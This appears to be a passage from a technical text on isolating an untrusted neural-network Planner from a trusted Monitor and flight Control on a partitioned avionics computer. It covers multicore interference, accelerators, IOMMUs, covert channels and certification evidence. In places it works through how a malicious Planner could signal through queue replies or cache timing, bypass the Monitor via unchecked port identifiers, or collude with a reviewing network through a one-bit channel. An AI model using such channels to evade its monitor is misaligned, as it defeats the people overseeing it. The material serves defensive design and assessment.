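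The regulators' Certification Authorities Software Team published a position paper on multicore processors, CAST-32, in 2014 and revised it as CAST-32A in 2016. It was succeeded by EASA's AMC 20-193 (2022) and the FAA's AC 20-193 (2024), both titled *Use of Multi-Core Processors*. Green Hills Software describes the two as substantially identical. Each sets out one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, and applicants may propose another. The guidance applies to processors with at least two active cores if the processor or any program on it is at Level A, B or C. It would cover a multicore version of the flight computer because the Monitor and Control are at Level A.

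For Level A and B systems, the main technical objectives require the applicant to:

- **Identify the interference channels.** These include shared caches, memory, interconnects and peripherals. If engineers discover another channel late in the project, they have to treat it the same way.
- **Mitigate the interference and verify that the mitigation works.** Applicants can leave a channel alone if they show that it can't affect the software in its final configuration.
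- **Check the total demand.** The programs' worst-case demands must not exceed what the processor and its interconnect can supply.
- **Verify function and timing.** Every program must work correctly and finish in time while all the others are running.
- **Contain failures of the processor.** The applicant may use a "safety net" outside the processor to detect and handle them.

At Level C, applicants can skip the interference analysis if the safety assessment doesn't require robust partitioning, but they then have to test all the programs together.

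If a platform has robust partitioning, each supplier can test its program and measure its worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise, engineers have to test a program with everything else running, unless they have shown that interference doesn't affect the program or has been mitigated.

Robust time partitioning has a weaker meaning on a multicore processor than on a single core. It requires that no partition use more than its allotted time, whether the other cores are idle or busy. Rapita Systems interprets this as allowing interference as long as every partition still meets its critical deadlines. Under the Alternative Gold Standard, other partitions could not affect a program's performance at all.

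Testing Control only beside the real Planner would be weak evidence, because the Planner might access memory differently with other inputs or after retraining. Engineers should also replace the Planner with programs that stress each channel as hard as possible, which VanderLeest and Thompson of Rapita Systems call interference generators. They first measure how sensitive the hardware and operating system are to each generator, then time the real application while the generators run.

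The worst interference generator is hard to find. *Taking a closer look at memory interference effects in commercial-off-the-shelf multicore SoCs* (Carletti, Serafini and colleagues, 2025) tested an Nvidia and a Xilinx chip and found that the worst access pattern depends on the chip, and that realistic programs slow down most when others push their data out of the cache. Engineers therefore can't assume, as they often do, that the worst generator is a program that constantly accesses main memory and never finds its data in the cache.

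On an Intel processor with high-bandwidth memory, Mamandipoor and colleagues found that programs writing 14 GB/s to random addresses caused no visible slowdown, but writing less than 1 GB/s to a single memory bank caused a slowdown of about 2,000 times. Engineers who tested only with random addresses would have missed this interference.

VanderLeest and Thompson accept that nobody can test every access pattern, partly because processors may contain undocumented shared resources. They recommend a requirement to limit the effect of the interference channels that analysis has identified as significant. This makes the testing feasible, but it leaves out any channel that the analysis missed or wrongly judged insignificant.

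### Mitigations and their costs

Cache partitioning gives each core its own part of the shared cache. A kernel can do this by choosing memory addresses that map to different parts, a technique called page colouring. Each program then has less cache, which slows some programs much more than others. *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) reports one case in which adding cache partitions cut a benchmark's slowdown from 34.3 times to 1.2 times. Another benchmark, sift, was mostly unaffected by the amount of cache.

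Partitioning a cache's space doesn't separate its buffers or banks. When Bechtel and Yun attacked eight benchmarks on the Raspberry Pi 3, seven slowed down more with partitioning than without it.

Bandwidth limits deal with more of the channels. MemGuard, a Linux tool, counts each core's memory accesses and stops the core when it has used its budget for the current period, typically 1 ms. Bechtel and Yun added a separate limit for writes. Limiting the attackers to 100 MB/s of writes cut the slowdown from 345 times to 1.34 times, and a 50 MB/s limit cut it to 1.2 times. Most ordinary programs ran almost normally under these limits because they write relatively little.

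A bandwidth limit that ignores banks must be set low enough for the case where all the traffic hits one bank. In a simulated four-core RISC-V processor, Sullivan and colleagues had to restrict three cores to 53 MB/s to keep the slowdown on the fourth to about 10%. At that rate, a neural network with 53 MB of weights would need one second to read them once from main memory.

A proposed hardware design gives each memory bank its own budget. Ordinary programs on the restricted cores ran 5.74 times faster on average than under a single overall limit, while the protected program slowed by a factor of at most 1.13. The extra circuits took up less than 0.5% of the chip's area and reduced its maximum clock speed by 3%.

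Current Intel and AMD processors don't appear to have per-bank limits. When Mamandipoor and colleagues tested the existing bandwidth controls against their single-bank attack, Intel's failed even at its strictest setting. AMD's worked with a limit of 256 MB/s but failed at 512 MB/s. An applicant therefore can't cite a bandwidth control as a mitigation without testing the exact processor and setting. The researchers also wrote software for the Intel processor that detects full queues instead of high bandwidth, which reduced the language model's slowdown to about 8%.

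The surest way to prevent interference between cores is to idle all but one. If designers switch the others off permanently, the multicore guidance no longer applies, but they lose most of the processor's computing power. They can instead give critical partitions exclusive time slots, during which the other cores stop. Parkinson describes synchronised schedules on an eight-core processor that keep the cores from handling data of different classifications at the same time. The same technique can protect timing.

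Suppose the flight computer gets a second core for the Planner:

| Time (ms) | Core 1 | Core 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Monitor, then Control | Idle |
| 6–20 | Maintenance until 14 ms, then idle | Planner |
| 20–26 | Monitor, then Control | Idle |
| 26–40 | Idle | Planner |

The Planner now gets 28 ms per frame instead of 16 ms. A 24 ms inference that begins at 6 ms ends at 36 ms, and the Monitor can read the proposal at 40 ms. On a single core, the inference began at 14 ms and the Monitor couldn't read the proposal until 80 ms. However, this schedule leaves core 2 idle 30% of the time. Maintenance might slow the Planner down, but neither runs at the same time as the Monitor or Control.

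The shared cache may still be full of the Planner's data when the Monitor starts, so the Monitor needs the same timing margin as on a single core. Before the Monitor starts, the kernel must also make sure that core 2's queued writes to memory have finished and that no device is still processing requests from the Planner.

### Why accelerators are hard to partition

A timer that can stop a core may not stop an accelerator. Running a neural network consists largely of multiplications that can be done in parallel, and a graphics processor (GPU) or dedicated AI chip can do thousands at once. A program on an ordinary core prepares the job, a driver puts it in a queue, and the accelerator fetches the weights and input by DMA.

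The driver is the first obstacle to assurance. GPU drivers are large, and manufacturers often supply important parts without source code, including the firmware that runs on the GPU. If such a driver runs inside the kernel, it has to meet the same assurance level as the kernel, which is hardly possible without the source. It is better to run the driver in the Planner's partition, where it can stay untrusted as long as other hardware controls which memory the accelerator can reach.

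Many accelerators also run each job to completion. Some newer GPUs can pause a job, but they may have to save megabytes of register contents, whereas an ordinary core has very little to save. If the Planner starts a long job just before its slot ends, the accelerator may keep using memory throughout the Monitor's and Control's slots. Developers can split the network into short jobs, but an untrusted Planner might still submit long ones. A trusted component therefore has to control the job queue and be able to stop or reset the accelerator.

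The time a job takes can also vary. The accelerator may slow its clock when hot, and its internal scheduling is often undocumented. According to Carletti and colleagues, accelerators on modern chips typically share main memory with the ordinary cores, so each can delay the other. They measured only the cores and left accelerator interference for future work. Tools like MemGuard may miss this interference, because counters for each core's memory accesses don't include the accelerator's.

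### What an IOMMU does

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) restricts devices to the memory assigned to them, as the MMU does for programs. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) lists both among the common techniques for keeping partitions' memory separate.

Before the accelerator starts, the kernel fills in a table of the memory areas the accelerator may use. Each memory request from the accelerator carries an identifier, which the IOMMU uses to find the right table. If the table permits the access, the IOMMU translates the address. Otherwise, it blocks the request and reports an error. If the table lists only the Planner's memory, a faulty driver can corrupt the Planner's data but not Control's.

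The IOMMU controls where a device reads and writes, but not how much traffic it creates or when. It also may not distinguish between two partitions that use the same GPU. Keeping their jobs apart then depends on the GPU's own memory protection, which the driver usually sets up. Giving the GPU to only one partition avoids this dependence.

Some products make sharing a GPU safer. Several of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can split into up to seven instances, each with its own processing units and share of the GPU's cache and memory. Vulkan SC, a programming interface for safety-critical systems, moves compilation offline and makes memory use more predictable, so the driver can be simpler. Neither guarantees Control's access to memory that its core shares with a GPU.

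### Where to run the AI component

The flight computer's designers have four options for the Planner:

| Location | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Time slot on a shared core | Needs the least hardware and avoids interference between cores. The strongest kernel proofs apply to single-core systems. | The Planner gets only 16 ms per frame, which limits the size of the network. |
| Its own core | The Planner gets more time and can run while other partitions are running. | The designers need evidence about every interference channel, or have to idle the core during critical slots. |
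| Its own accelerator on the same chip | Can run much larger networks without adding a computer. | The accelerator needs an IOMMU and a trusted way to stop it, and may compete with Control for memory. |
| A separate computer | Shares no cache, memory or processor with Control. The driver can stay untrusted. | Adds weight, wiring, power use and cooling, and the data link adds delay. |

The shared core is the best choice if the network is small and a proposal every two frames is enough. If the Planner needs more time, a sensible next step is a second core with exclusive slots for the Monitor and Control. Letting the Planner run continuously on that core would give it 40 ms per frame instead of 28 ms, but the designers would have to show that no pattern of memory access by the Planner could make Control late. With current processors, the extra 12 ms does not seem to justify that work.

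A network that needs an accelerator is usually better run on a separate computer. The multicore guidance exempts interactions between cores, including graphics processors under another core's control, if the cores are linked only by conventional avionics data buses and don't share memory or a cache. A separate computer also comes close to Rushby's Gold Standard. The flight computer still has to limit the time it spends on incoming messages, because a faulty Planner could otherwise overload it through the link.

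A small drone may not have room for a second computer. Its designers could put the accelerator on the shared chip if a trusted component starts only jobs that will finish before the Monitor's next slot and resets the accelerator if a job overruns.

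## Covert channels between partitions

A program that can delay another program can also send it a message. If the Planner delays Maintenance in some frames and not in others, Maintenance can read the pattern as ones and zeros, even though the policy architecture allows no communication between them. Such a covert channel can exist even if every program meets its deadlines and none can write to another's memory.

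### Why a safe partition can still leak

A "dirty" register still holds the previous partition's value after a switch. This may be acceptable for safety but not for security, as with shared scratch memory. The old value can't harm a program that always sets the register before using it, but a malicious program would read the value first. A 64-bit register could leak 64 bits at every switch.

Avionics is stricter about timing channels than computer security is. Rushby notes that security engineers typically accepted a timing channel once they had slowed it to less than 10 bits per second, for example by adding random delays or making clocks less precise. In a partitioned aircraft computer, any timing channel shows that one partition can change the timing another observes, and random delays would make that worse. The newer multicore guidance is more lenient. It allows some interference as long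 as each partition stays within its allotted time, so a computer could satisfy it and still have timing channels.

In a storage channel, the sender changes something the receiver can read, such as a leftover register or the status of a queue. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, and the receiver needs some kind of clock. A proof of noninterference can rule out storage channels because they appear in a model of the kernel's state, but the usual models leave out time, so the proof doesn't cover timing channels.

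### The "queue full" reply

On the flight computer, the Control partition sends fault records to the Maintenance partition through a queuing port, and no channel is configured in the other direction. ARINC 653 doesn't allow a queuing channel to lose messages, so the kernel has to report to Control when the queue is full. Whether it is full depends on what Maintenance has read, so Maintenance can pass information back to Control by choosing when to read.

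Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication*, discovered this channel when they tried to prove that the standard's communication services were secure. If Control and Maintenance were both malicious, they could use it like this:

1. Control sends records until the kernel replies that the queue is full.
2. In its own slot, Maintenance reads one record to signal a 1, or reads nothing to signal a 0.
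3. In the next frame, Control sends one more record. If the kernel accepts it, the bit was 1. If the kernel replies "full", the bit was 0.

The queue is full again after either result, so the two programs can repeat the last two steps indefinitely.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, found the same channel in the 2019 edition of the standard, which covers multicore processors. They also found that the send and receive services don't check whether a port belongs to the partition using it, so a program could guess the identifier of another partition's port and use it to pass information along a channel it has no right to use.

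Both flaws were already known from the single-core standard. In *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017) listed six channels and looked for them by hand in the source code of three kernels: VxWorks 653 version 2.2, XtratuM 3.7.3 and the 2014 release of POK.

| Channel | Where the reviewers found it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Queue full" reply | The standard and all three kernels | Let the queue lose messages |
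| Unchecked port identifiers | The standard and VxWorks 653 | Check that the caller owns the port |
| Unchecked process identifiers | The standard and VxWorks 653 | Check that the caller owns the process |
| One shared supply of port identifiers | VxWorks 653 | Assign identifiers in the configuration |
| One shared supply of process identifiers | None of the kernels | Number each partition's processes separately |
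| Scheduling that depends on what partitions are doing | Optional modes of VxWorks 653 and XtratuM | Use only the fixed schedule |

The shared identifier pools leak information very slowly, because a program has to use up a whole pool to send one bit. The scheduling channel is a timing channel, in which a high-priority partition controls when a lower-priority one runs. Priority scheduling would have finished the Planner's inference 10 ms sooner, but it would also have opened this channel.

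Calling the unchecked identifiers a "leak" greatly understates the problem. On a kernel with this flaw, the Planner might guess the identifier of the Monitor's outgoing port and send Control a proposal that the Monitor never approved. It might also stop one of Control's processes. The review covered old versions, and newer ones may differ. The standard's wording also seems open to interpretation, since Zhao and colleagues' 2015 paper describes the send service as rejecting a port from another partition. Assessors therefore have to look for the check in the kernel's code.

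### What a second core can see

Some storage channels exist only when several cores run at once. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified kernel that counts attempts to send messages to each program. Its send operation adds 1 to the recipient's counter, checks whether the policy permits the message, and subtracts 1 if it doesn't.

On a single core, a forbidden attempt leaves no trace because no other program runs until the operation has finished. On two cores, the intended receiver can read the counter between the addition and the subtraction, so the sender can signal by making forbidden attempts even though the kernel rejects every one. The counter is only an example, not one of the flaws in ARINC 653, but a kernel's developers could easily introduce something similar.

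The revised send operation checks permission before it changes anything and never reveals whether the queue was full. With the ownership check that ARINC 653 needs, it looks like this:

```
send(port, message):
    if the port doesn't belong to the calling partition: stop
    lock the queue
    if the queue has room: add the message
    unlock the queue
    give the same reply whether or not there was room
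```

To prove the revised design secure, Sun and colleagues first described a simple system in which each send or receive happens in one indivisible step, and proved that it has no forbidden flows. They then compared a more detailed version with it step by step. Each small step must either be invisible to every other partition or match a step that the same partition takes in the simple system. When a program sends a message, only the step that unlocks the queue has a match, because other partitions can't see the queue while it is locked. The early counter update fails this test because other partitions can see it and it matches no step in the simple system. Older methods that treat the whole operation as one step would not detect it.

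The proof, checked in the Isabelle/HOL theorem prover, covers start-up, partition scheduling and queuing channels on several cores. It doesn't cover sampling ports or the services that manage processes. Sun and colleagues translated the standard by hand from English and pseudocode, so the proof depends on that translation being correct. It applies to a model of the revised standard, not to any vendor's code.

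The model also leaves out timing. For example, a partition on another core could measure how long it waits for the queue's lock, and this wouldn't count as a leak in the model.

### The cost of losing messages silently

Zhao and colleagues considered two other ways to close the queue channel. A queue with no size limit would never be full, but a sender could use up the computer's memory. The kernel could instead make the sender wait for space, but in their model communication services can't block a partition. On the flight computer, waiting would be unacceptable anyway, because Maintenance could stop Control by not reading. Control could also tell that Maintenance had read something when the wait ended.

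The remaining option is to let messages be lost, which departs from the standard. Control could no longer detect that a fault record had been lost, so it couldn't keep a copy and resend it later. Engineers can reduce the risk by limiting how many records Control sends per frame and making the queue large enough to hold them. They can also number the records so that Maintenance can detect gaps. But if Maintenance stops reading altogether, records will still be lost without Control detecting it.

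For this queue, the standard's "full" reply looks like the better choice. Control is trusted software, and its assessors can verify that it responds only by discarding or saving the record. The designers should add the return path to the policy architecture as a permitted flow. Silent loss makes more sense when the sender is untrusted and the receiver knows something the sender shouldn't.

### Timing channels through the processor

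If Maintenance and the Planner share a core, the Planner can signal Maintenance through the cache. Maintenance first fills the cache with its own data. The Planner then runs and either replaces some of that data or leaves it in place. When Maintenance runs again, it times its memory accesses, and slow accesses mean that the Planner replaced the data. A fixed schedule doesn't prevent this and even helps the two programs take turns.

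Earlier programs also leave traces in other processor components, including the TLB, which stores address translations, and the branch predictor, which predicts which instructions will come next. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) measured how much information one program could pass to another through each of these components on an Intel Haswell and an Arm Cortex-A9 processor, with and without its defence in the seL4 kernel.

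The table gives the average information per signal, in thousandths of a bit. The numbers in parentheses are the amount of apparent leakage that noise alone could produce.

| Shared component | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
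| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

Without protection, the Intel data cache carried 4 bits per signal. With protection, none of the Arm results exceeded the noise. On the protected Intel processor, the instruction cache leak barely exceeded the noise, but the second-level cache still leaked about 50 thousandths of a bit per signal. Ge and colleagues attribute this leak to the prefetcher, which loads data the processor expects to need soon. Turning it off reduced the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still slightly above the noise limit of 4.1 thousandths.

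### How time protection works

Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms that keep one partition's activity from affecting the timing another partition observes. When switching partitions, the kernel flushes the small caches, the TLB and the branch predictor. Flushing a large cache takes too long, so the kernel divides it between partitions by page colouring, which engineers also use against interference between cores.

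The kernel also needs to be divided. When two programs share a copy of the kernel, one can signal to the other by varying its system calls, because the other can detect which parts of the cache the kernel used. Ge and colleagues sent 0.79 bits every 2 ms this way, or 395 bits per second, even though the programs' own memory was already divided. Giving each partition its own copy of the kernel reduced the leak to 0.0006 bits.

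Flushing creates another channel because the kernel must first write changed data back to memory. The more data the previous partition changed, the longer this takes and the later the next partition starts. On the Arm processor, this delay alone carried 1.4 bits per switch. To close the channel, the kernel pads each flush by waiting until a fixed time has passed, long enough for the worst case. It also blocks interrupts from other partitions' devices, since a program could otherwise signal by setting a timer to go off during another partition's slot.

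Padding makes an aircraft computer's timing more predictable, unlike random delays. Emptying the cache at every switch lets the Monitor start from the same conditions whatever the Planner did, and padding removes the variation in how long the emptying takes.

In the tests, a padded switch took 58.8 microseconds on the Intel processor and 62.5 on the Arm. The flight computer's single-core schedule has eight switches per frame, including the one into the spare slot. At 62.5 microseconds each, they would take 0.5 ms of each 40 ms frame, or 1.25%. Each 2 ms Monitor slot would lose about 3% of its time.

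Dividing the cache also affects program speed. Most of the benchmarks slowed by less than 2%, although one slowed by 6.5% on the Arm processor when it had half the cache. With full protection and an attacking program also running, the benchmarks ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster. Some ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache.

### What the hardware allows

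The kernel can flush only the state that the processor provides a way to flush. The Intel processor had no instruction for emptying just the first-level caches, so Ge and colleagues had the kernel fill them with other data. This relies on guesses about how the cache replaces its contents, which Intel doesn't document. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes time protection and the hardware mechanisms it needs mathematically, so that researchers can connect this description to seL4's existing proofs about storage channels.

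Researchers have had better results with open-source RISC-V processors, which they can modify. *A Heterogeneous RISC-V based SoC for Secure Nano-UAV Navigation* (2024) describes a navigation chip for very small drones. The chip has an instruction, fence.t, that clears the processor's leftover state. The instruction adds fewer than 320 clock cycles to a context switch, and with it, a test of the data cache no longer showed a channel. This cache sends every change to memory immediately, so a flush has nothing to write back.

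A faster processor is harder to clear. For example, it may keep a program's registers in changing physical locations and use a table to find them. That table can affect timing, but erasing it would lose the program's data. The method in *fence.t.s* therefore saves the registers to memory, clears almost everything in the core and then reloads the registers. The processor needed only one new instruction, with no notable effect on the chip's area or speed. Benchmarks ran 1.0% slower on average and less than 1.6% slower in the worst case, with a switch every 10 million cycles. At 1 GHz that is every 10 ms, so the flight computer, which switches about twice as often, would probably slow down more.

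Clearing a core at each switch doesn't close channels between programs that run at the same time on different cores. Dividing the shared cache closes one such channel, but the programs also share memory bandwidth. One program can signal by using more or less of it, and the other can measure what remains. Ge and colleagues left this channel out of their work and thought closing it was probably impossible with the hardware of the time. They assumed that only one partition at a time would run while secret data was in use.

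The flight computer's two-core schedule doesn't meet that condition. It keeps the Monitor and Control apart from the Planner, but Maintenance and the Planner run at the same time from 6 to 14 ms. If those two must not communicate, the designers have to separate them too, which would reduce the Planner's time from 28 ms per frame to 20 ms.

### When 25 bits a second matters

Suppose two partitions on the flight computer can pass one bit in each 40 ms frame, as with the queue:

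```
1 bit / 0.040 s   = 25 bits per second
25 × 3,600 s      = 90,000 bits per hour
90,000 / 8        = 11,250 bytes, or about 11 kilobytes per hour
```

This is more than the 10 bits per second that security engineers used to tolerate. The queue could carry even more, because Maintenance could vary how many records it reads and Control could count how many new ones fit.

Whether the rate matters depends first on what data the untrusted component holds. At 25 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in about 10 seconds. On a military aircraft, the Planner might hold the planned route or the range of a secret sensor, both of which fit easily into 11 kilobytes, about an hour of transmission. It could pass them to Maintenance, and they would leave the aircraft when a technician downloaded the fault records. Copying a neural network with 53 MB of weights would take more than six months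 of continuous operation, so this channel is a much smaller threat to the weights than to a key.

A component can also leak secrets unintentionally. Ge and colleagues reproduced an attack in which a spy program on another core monitored the shared cache while a victim program decrypted a file. The pattern of cache use revealed the victim's secret key. Dividing the cache stopped the attack. If Control holds keys for a radio link, the designers have to consider this kind of attack by the Planner, even though Control is trusted.

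Slowing a channel doesn't help much when the danger is that two components will coordinate. Suppose the designers add a second neural network to review the Planner's proposals, and the safety case relies on the two networks making independent mistakes. If both were malicious, the Planner could use a single bit to signal which bad proposal to approve, so a channel that carried one bit per hour might be enough. The designers would have to close every channel between the networks, put them on separate computers, or stop relying on their independence.

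If the flight computer holds no secrets and only the integrity of flight control matters, a covert channel of 25 bits per second is harmless. The Monitor checks each proposal by its content, and Control has no code to detect hidden signals in cache delays. Sending data to Maintenance gives the Planner no new way to command the actuators. The designers could then reasonably omit time protection, provided they have dealt with the effect of interference on deadlines. They would still have to fix the unchecked port and process identifiers, because those could let the Planner bypass the Monitor.

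## Judging the evidence that the boundary holds

An assessor deciding whether to rely on a partitioned platform can rarely repeat the proofs, timing measurements and covert-channel tests. Most of the evidence is in documents: a safety approval, a security certificate, or a report by people who attacked the system. Each document applies to one version of the platform on one kind of hardware and leaves out some failures or attacks.

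### What DO-178C requires of partitioning

Developers who claim partitioning under DO-178C have to show that:

- no program can corrupt another partition's code, data, or input and output
- each program uses the shared processor only during its scheduled time
- a failure in hardware that only one program uses doesn't harm the others
- the partitioning software meets at least the level of the most critical program it separates
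- the system safety assessment covers any hardware that helps to provide the partitioning.

Confirming the integrity of the partitioning is its own verification objective. It applies at Levels A to D, and at Level A someone other than the developer must do the checking. Testing on the real hardware must also cover partitioning violations. Separate objectives require developers to show that configuration tables are correct and complete.

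DO-178C mainly addresses mistakes and doesn't require anyone to search for the sequence of kernel calls that a malicious Planner might try. Aircraft makers deal with attackers under separate standards, including DO-326A and DO-356A, so a Level A kernel may have had no security evaluation.

### Accepting a platform in steps

DO-297 lets assessors accept a shared computer piece by piece, in six tasks:

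| Task | What the assessor accepts on the flight computer |
|---|---|
| 1. Module | The board and kernel keep partitions apart, within stated limits of use |
| 2. Application | The Monitor works on that platform in its own partition |
| 3. System | All four partitions work together with the real configuration |
| 4. Aircraft | The computer works with the aircraft's sensors, actuators and other systems |
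| 5. Change | After a change, such as a retrained Planner, the earlier evidence still applies or engineers have replaced it |
| 6. Reuse | Evidence from one aircraft applies to another |

Acceptance isn't approval, because regulators still certify only the whole aircraft. It saves the next assessor from examining the same evidence again.

The platform's usage domain is its set of limits on use, which might include the number of active cores, the cache settings and the devices that may use DMA. The integrator has to show that the flight computer stays within these limits. If the supplier tested the kernel on one core and the integrator switches on a second, the platform evidence no longer applies to the computer.

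The steps save the most work when a component changes often, as the Planner probably will. Its developers can retrain the network without re-examining the Monitor's evidence, as long as that evidence didn't depend on how the old Planner behaved. If engineers timed the Monitor only while it ran alongside the old network, they have to time it again.

### Tests with a hostile partition

Krodel and Romanski's analysis starts from "partitioning fails" and works down to specific causes. Engineers can use these causes as a test list, putting a hostile program in the Planner's partition and having it try to trigger each one.

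| What the hostile program does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Tries to read, write and execute at addresses throughout memory | The memory hardware stops every access outside the partition |
| Calls every kernel service with bad addresses, wrong lengths and other partitions' port identifiers | The kernel refuses each call and keeps running |
| Loops forever, or causes an error just before its slot ends | The Monitor still starts at 20 ms |
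| Tells a device to copy data into Control's memory | The IOMMU blocks the copy |
| Crashes again and again | The kernel restarts or shuts down only that partition |
| Fills the cache before the Monitor runs | The Monitor still finishes within its 2 ms |

During each test, engineers record the outputs and timing of the Monitor and Control and compare them with a run in which the Planner's partition is empty. This comparison measures the system against the Alternative Gold Standard. Engineers also need to inject hardware faults, for example by flipping bits in the memory tables, because robust partitioning has to survive some of them.

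Testing cannot cover every combination of calls, so the supplier also needs an argument that the untested cases behave the same way. A formal proof provides that argument for part of a kernel's behaviour. For kernels without a proof, assessors depend on design reviews and test coverage.

### The Separation Kernel Protection Profile

Security evaluations commonly follow the Common Criteria, an international standard with evaluation assurance levels (EALs) from EAL1 to EAL7, the most rigorous. Under this standard, a protection profile sets out the requirements for one type of product, and a security target describes what a particular product claims to do.

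The US National Security Agency (NSA) published a protection profile for separation kernels in June 2007. According to the validation report *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007) from NIAP, the US programme that oversees these evaluations, the profile required evaluators to examine the hardware, configuration tools, start-up process and delivery to the customer as well as the running kernel. NSA also had to attack the product, and the vendor needed a plan for maintaining the rating after changes.

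The Separation Kernel Protection Profile claimed no EAL, though people often describe its standard as "EAL6+". Levin, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* that they started with the EAL6 requirements and added some from EAL7, such as formal methods and testing down to the source code. They then wrote new requirements for matters the Common Criteria didn't cover, including the hardware platform and secure start-up. The result matched no standard level, so its official rating was "High Robustness".

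NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for the kernel INTEGRITY-178B gives the assurance level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness", but NIAP's validation report for the same evaluation states that the product technically satisfies no EAL. When Levin and colleagues asked about the same label on an earlier certificate, NIAP replied that the product's security target covered the intent of all the EAL6 requirements and some from EAL7. Levin and colleagues objected that nobody had published criteria for assigning an EAL this way. The evaluation was demanding, but an assessor shouldn't treat this "EAL6+" as exactly one step above another vendor's EAL5.

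Like the Least Privilege architecture, the profile also had separate rules for partitions and for individual programs. Early drafts required both sets to permit an access, but some vendors wanted to use only one, and the final version allowed either set to be turned off in the configuration. Without the partition rules, the covert-channel requirements have nothing to apply to, so an assessor needs to know which rules are active.

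To find the programs that must be trusted, an integrator using the profile's method chooses a set of permitted flows that contains no loops. Any program that can cause a flow outside the set must be trusted. The flight computer has a loop from Control to the Planner, on to the Monitor and back to Control. If the designers leave the flow from the Monitor to Control out of the set, the Monitor must be trusted and the Planner needn't be. Leaving out the flow from the Planner to the Monitor would also break the loop, but then the Planner would have to be trusted. The method checks that a design is consistent, but the designers still have to choose sensibly which flow to leave out.

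### What the INTEGRITY-178B evaluations covered

INTEGRITY-178B, from Green Hills Software, was the first kernel evaluated against the profile. NIAP's *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) limits the result to one version of the kernel on one model of circuit card with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. A second evaluation, in 2011, covered a newer version of the kernel on the same card.

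In both evaluations, a commercial laboratory ran the vendor's whole automated test suite, which exercised every instruction and every branch in the code. The laboratory added only a few tests, mostly of the configuration tools. NSA's team then attacked the product with commercial and in-house tools and concluded that it could resist an attacker with "high attack potential". NSA's test is more persuasive because the attackers didn't work for the vendor and had tools the vendor didn't write. However, the public reports don't describe the attacks.

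The reports also contain several limits that matter for an untrusted component:

- **Covert channels:** the evaluation assumes that if any remain, every program on the machine is trustworthy enough that it won't misuse them. The Planner doesn't meet this assumption if it holds secrets. The kernel can shrink the remaining channels at some cost in speed, but customers need the vendor's help to calculate by how much.
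- **Cache:** NIAP's *Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) notes that the second-level cache was off and that nobody tested the kernel with it on. The validators expected customers to want it for speed and warned that turning it on could seriously affect security.
- **Devices:** the evaluated product had no device drivers. The 2008 report describes the card as having no security dependency on other devices on its bus. By 2011, NIAP had changed this to a warning that some of those devices may have to be trusted. A partition with direct access to certain device registers may need trust as well.

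An integrator who adds a network card, writes a driver for it and turns on the cache is using a different system from the one NSA attacked. The certificate therefore can't establish that the kernel is secure in the new system, though it may be.

Both certificates have lapsed. The first ended in July 2012, according to its entry in the sec-certs certificate database, *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*. The entry lists one maintenance update, from 2009, for a Joint Strike Fighter processor board with a different PowerPC chip. The second ended in November 2014, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*.

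### Why NSA withdrew the profile

NSA withdrew the profile in 2011. Its statement cites difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when applied to complex commodity platforms".

The INTEGRITY-178B evaluations help explain these difficulties. Because the profile includes the hardware, a new processor requires new evidence even if the kernel's code hardly changes. An ordinary workstation also has far more devices and built-in software than a single circuit card, and many of these can reach memory or run before the kernel starts. Evaluators would have to examine all of them, and the manufacturer might replace that workstation model before they finished.

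This criticism applies fully to a modern multicore chip with a graphics processor, the kind of hardware a large neural network needs, and less to a small avionics computer that stays in production for years.

NSA had never treated a certified kernel as sufficient in every case. Its 2009 *IA Guidance Executive Summary* describes four scenarios for embedded systems built on evaluated separation kernels. It gives detailed guidance for three and recommends redesigning the system in the fourth, because no reasonable guidance would protect it well enough.

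Despite the withdrawal, NSA called separation kernels "sound design choices for security-critical systems" and advised kernel developers to keep consulting the profile, according to Aviation Today. But the agency stopped supporting the certification of operating systems on their own and instead looked at the evidence for each complete system.

### The dispute between Green Hills and SYSGO

In 2020, two competing kernel vendors disagreed in Aviation Today about the value of the old certificates. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills said that INTEGRITY-178 was the only operating system certified against the profile, which he called much stricter than DO-326A. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, which makes PikeOS, replied that, as far as SYSGO knew, nobody had maintained those certificates since the profile was withdrawn. Any weakness found later would therefore remain in the certified versions.

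Jaenicke accepted that this was "technically correct" but called it irrelevant. He said that Green Hills supplies its customers with updated code and new evidence for each project, and that the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities had no entries for INTEGRITY-178.

Jastroch is right about the certificates, but Jaenicke may still be right about the product. An assessor can settle this for a particular aircraft by asking Green Hills for the newer evidence and checking that it covers the exact version in use. The absence of catalogue entries is weaker support, because few outside researchers can obtain and test a specialised avionics kernel. Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* advertises "EAL 6+ High Robustness", so customers need to ask which version and hardware it refers to.

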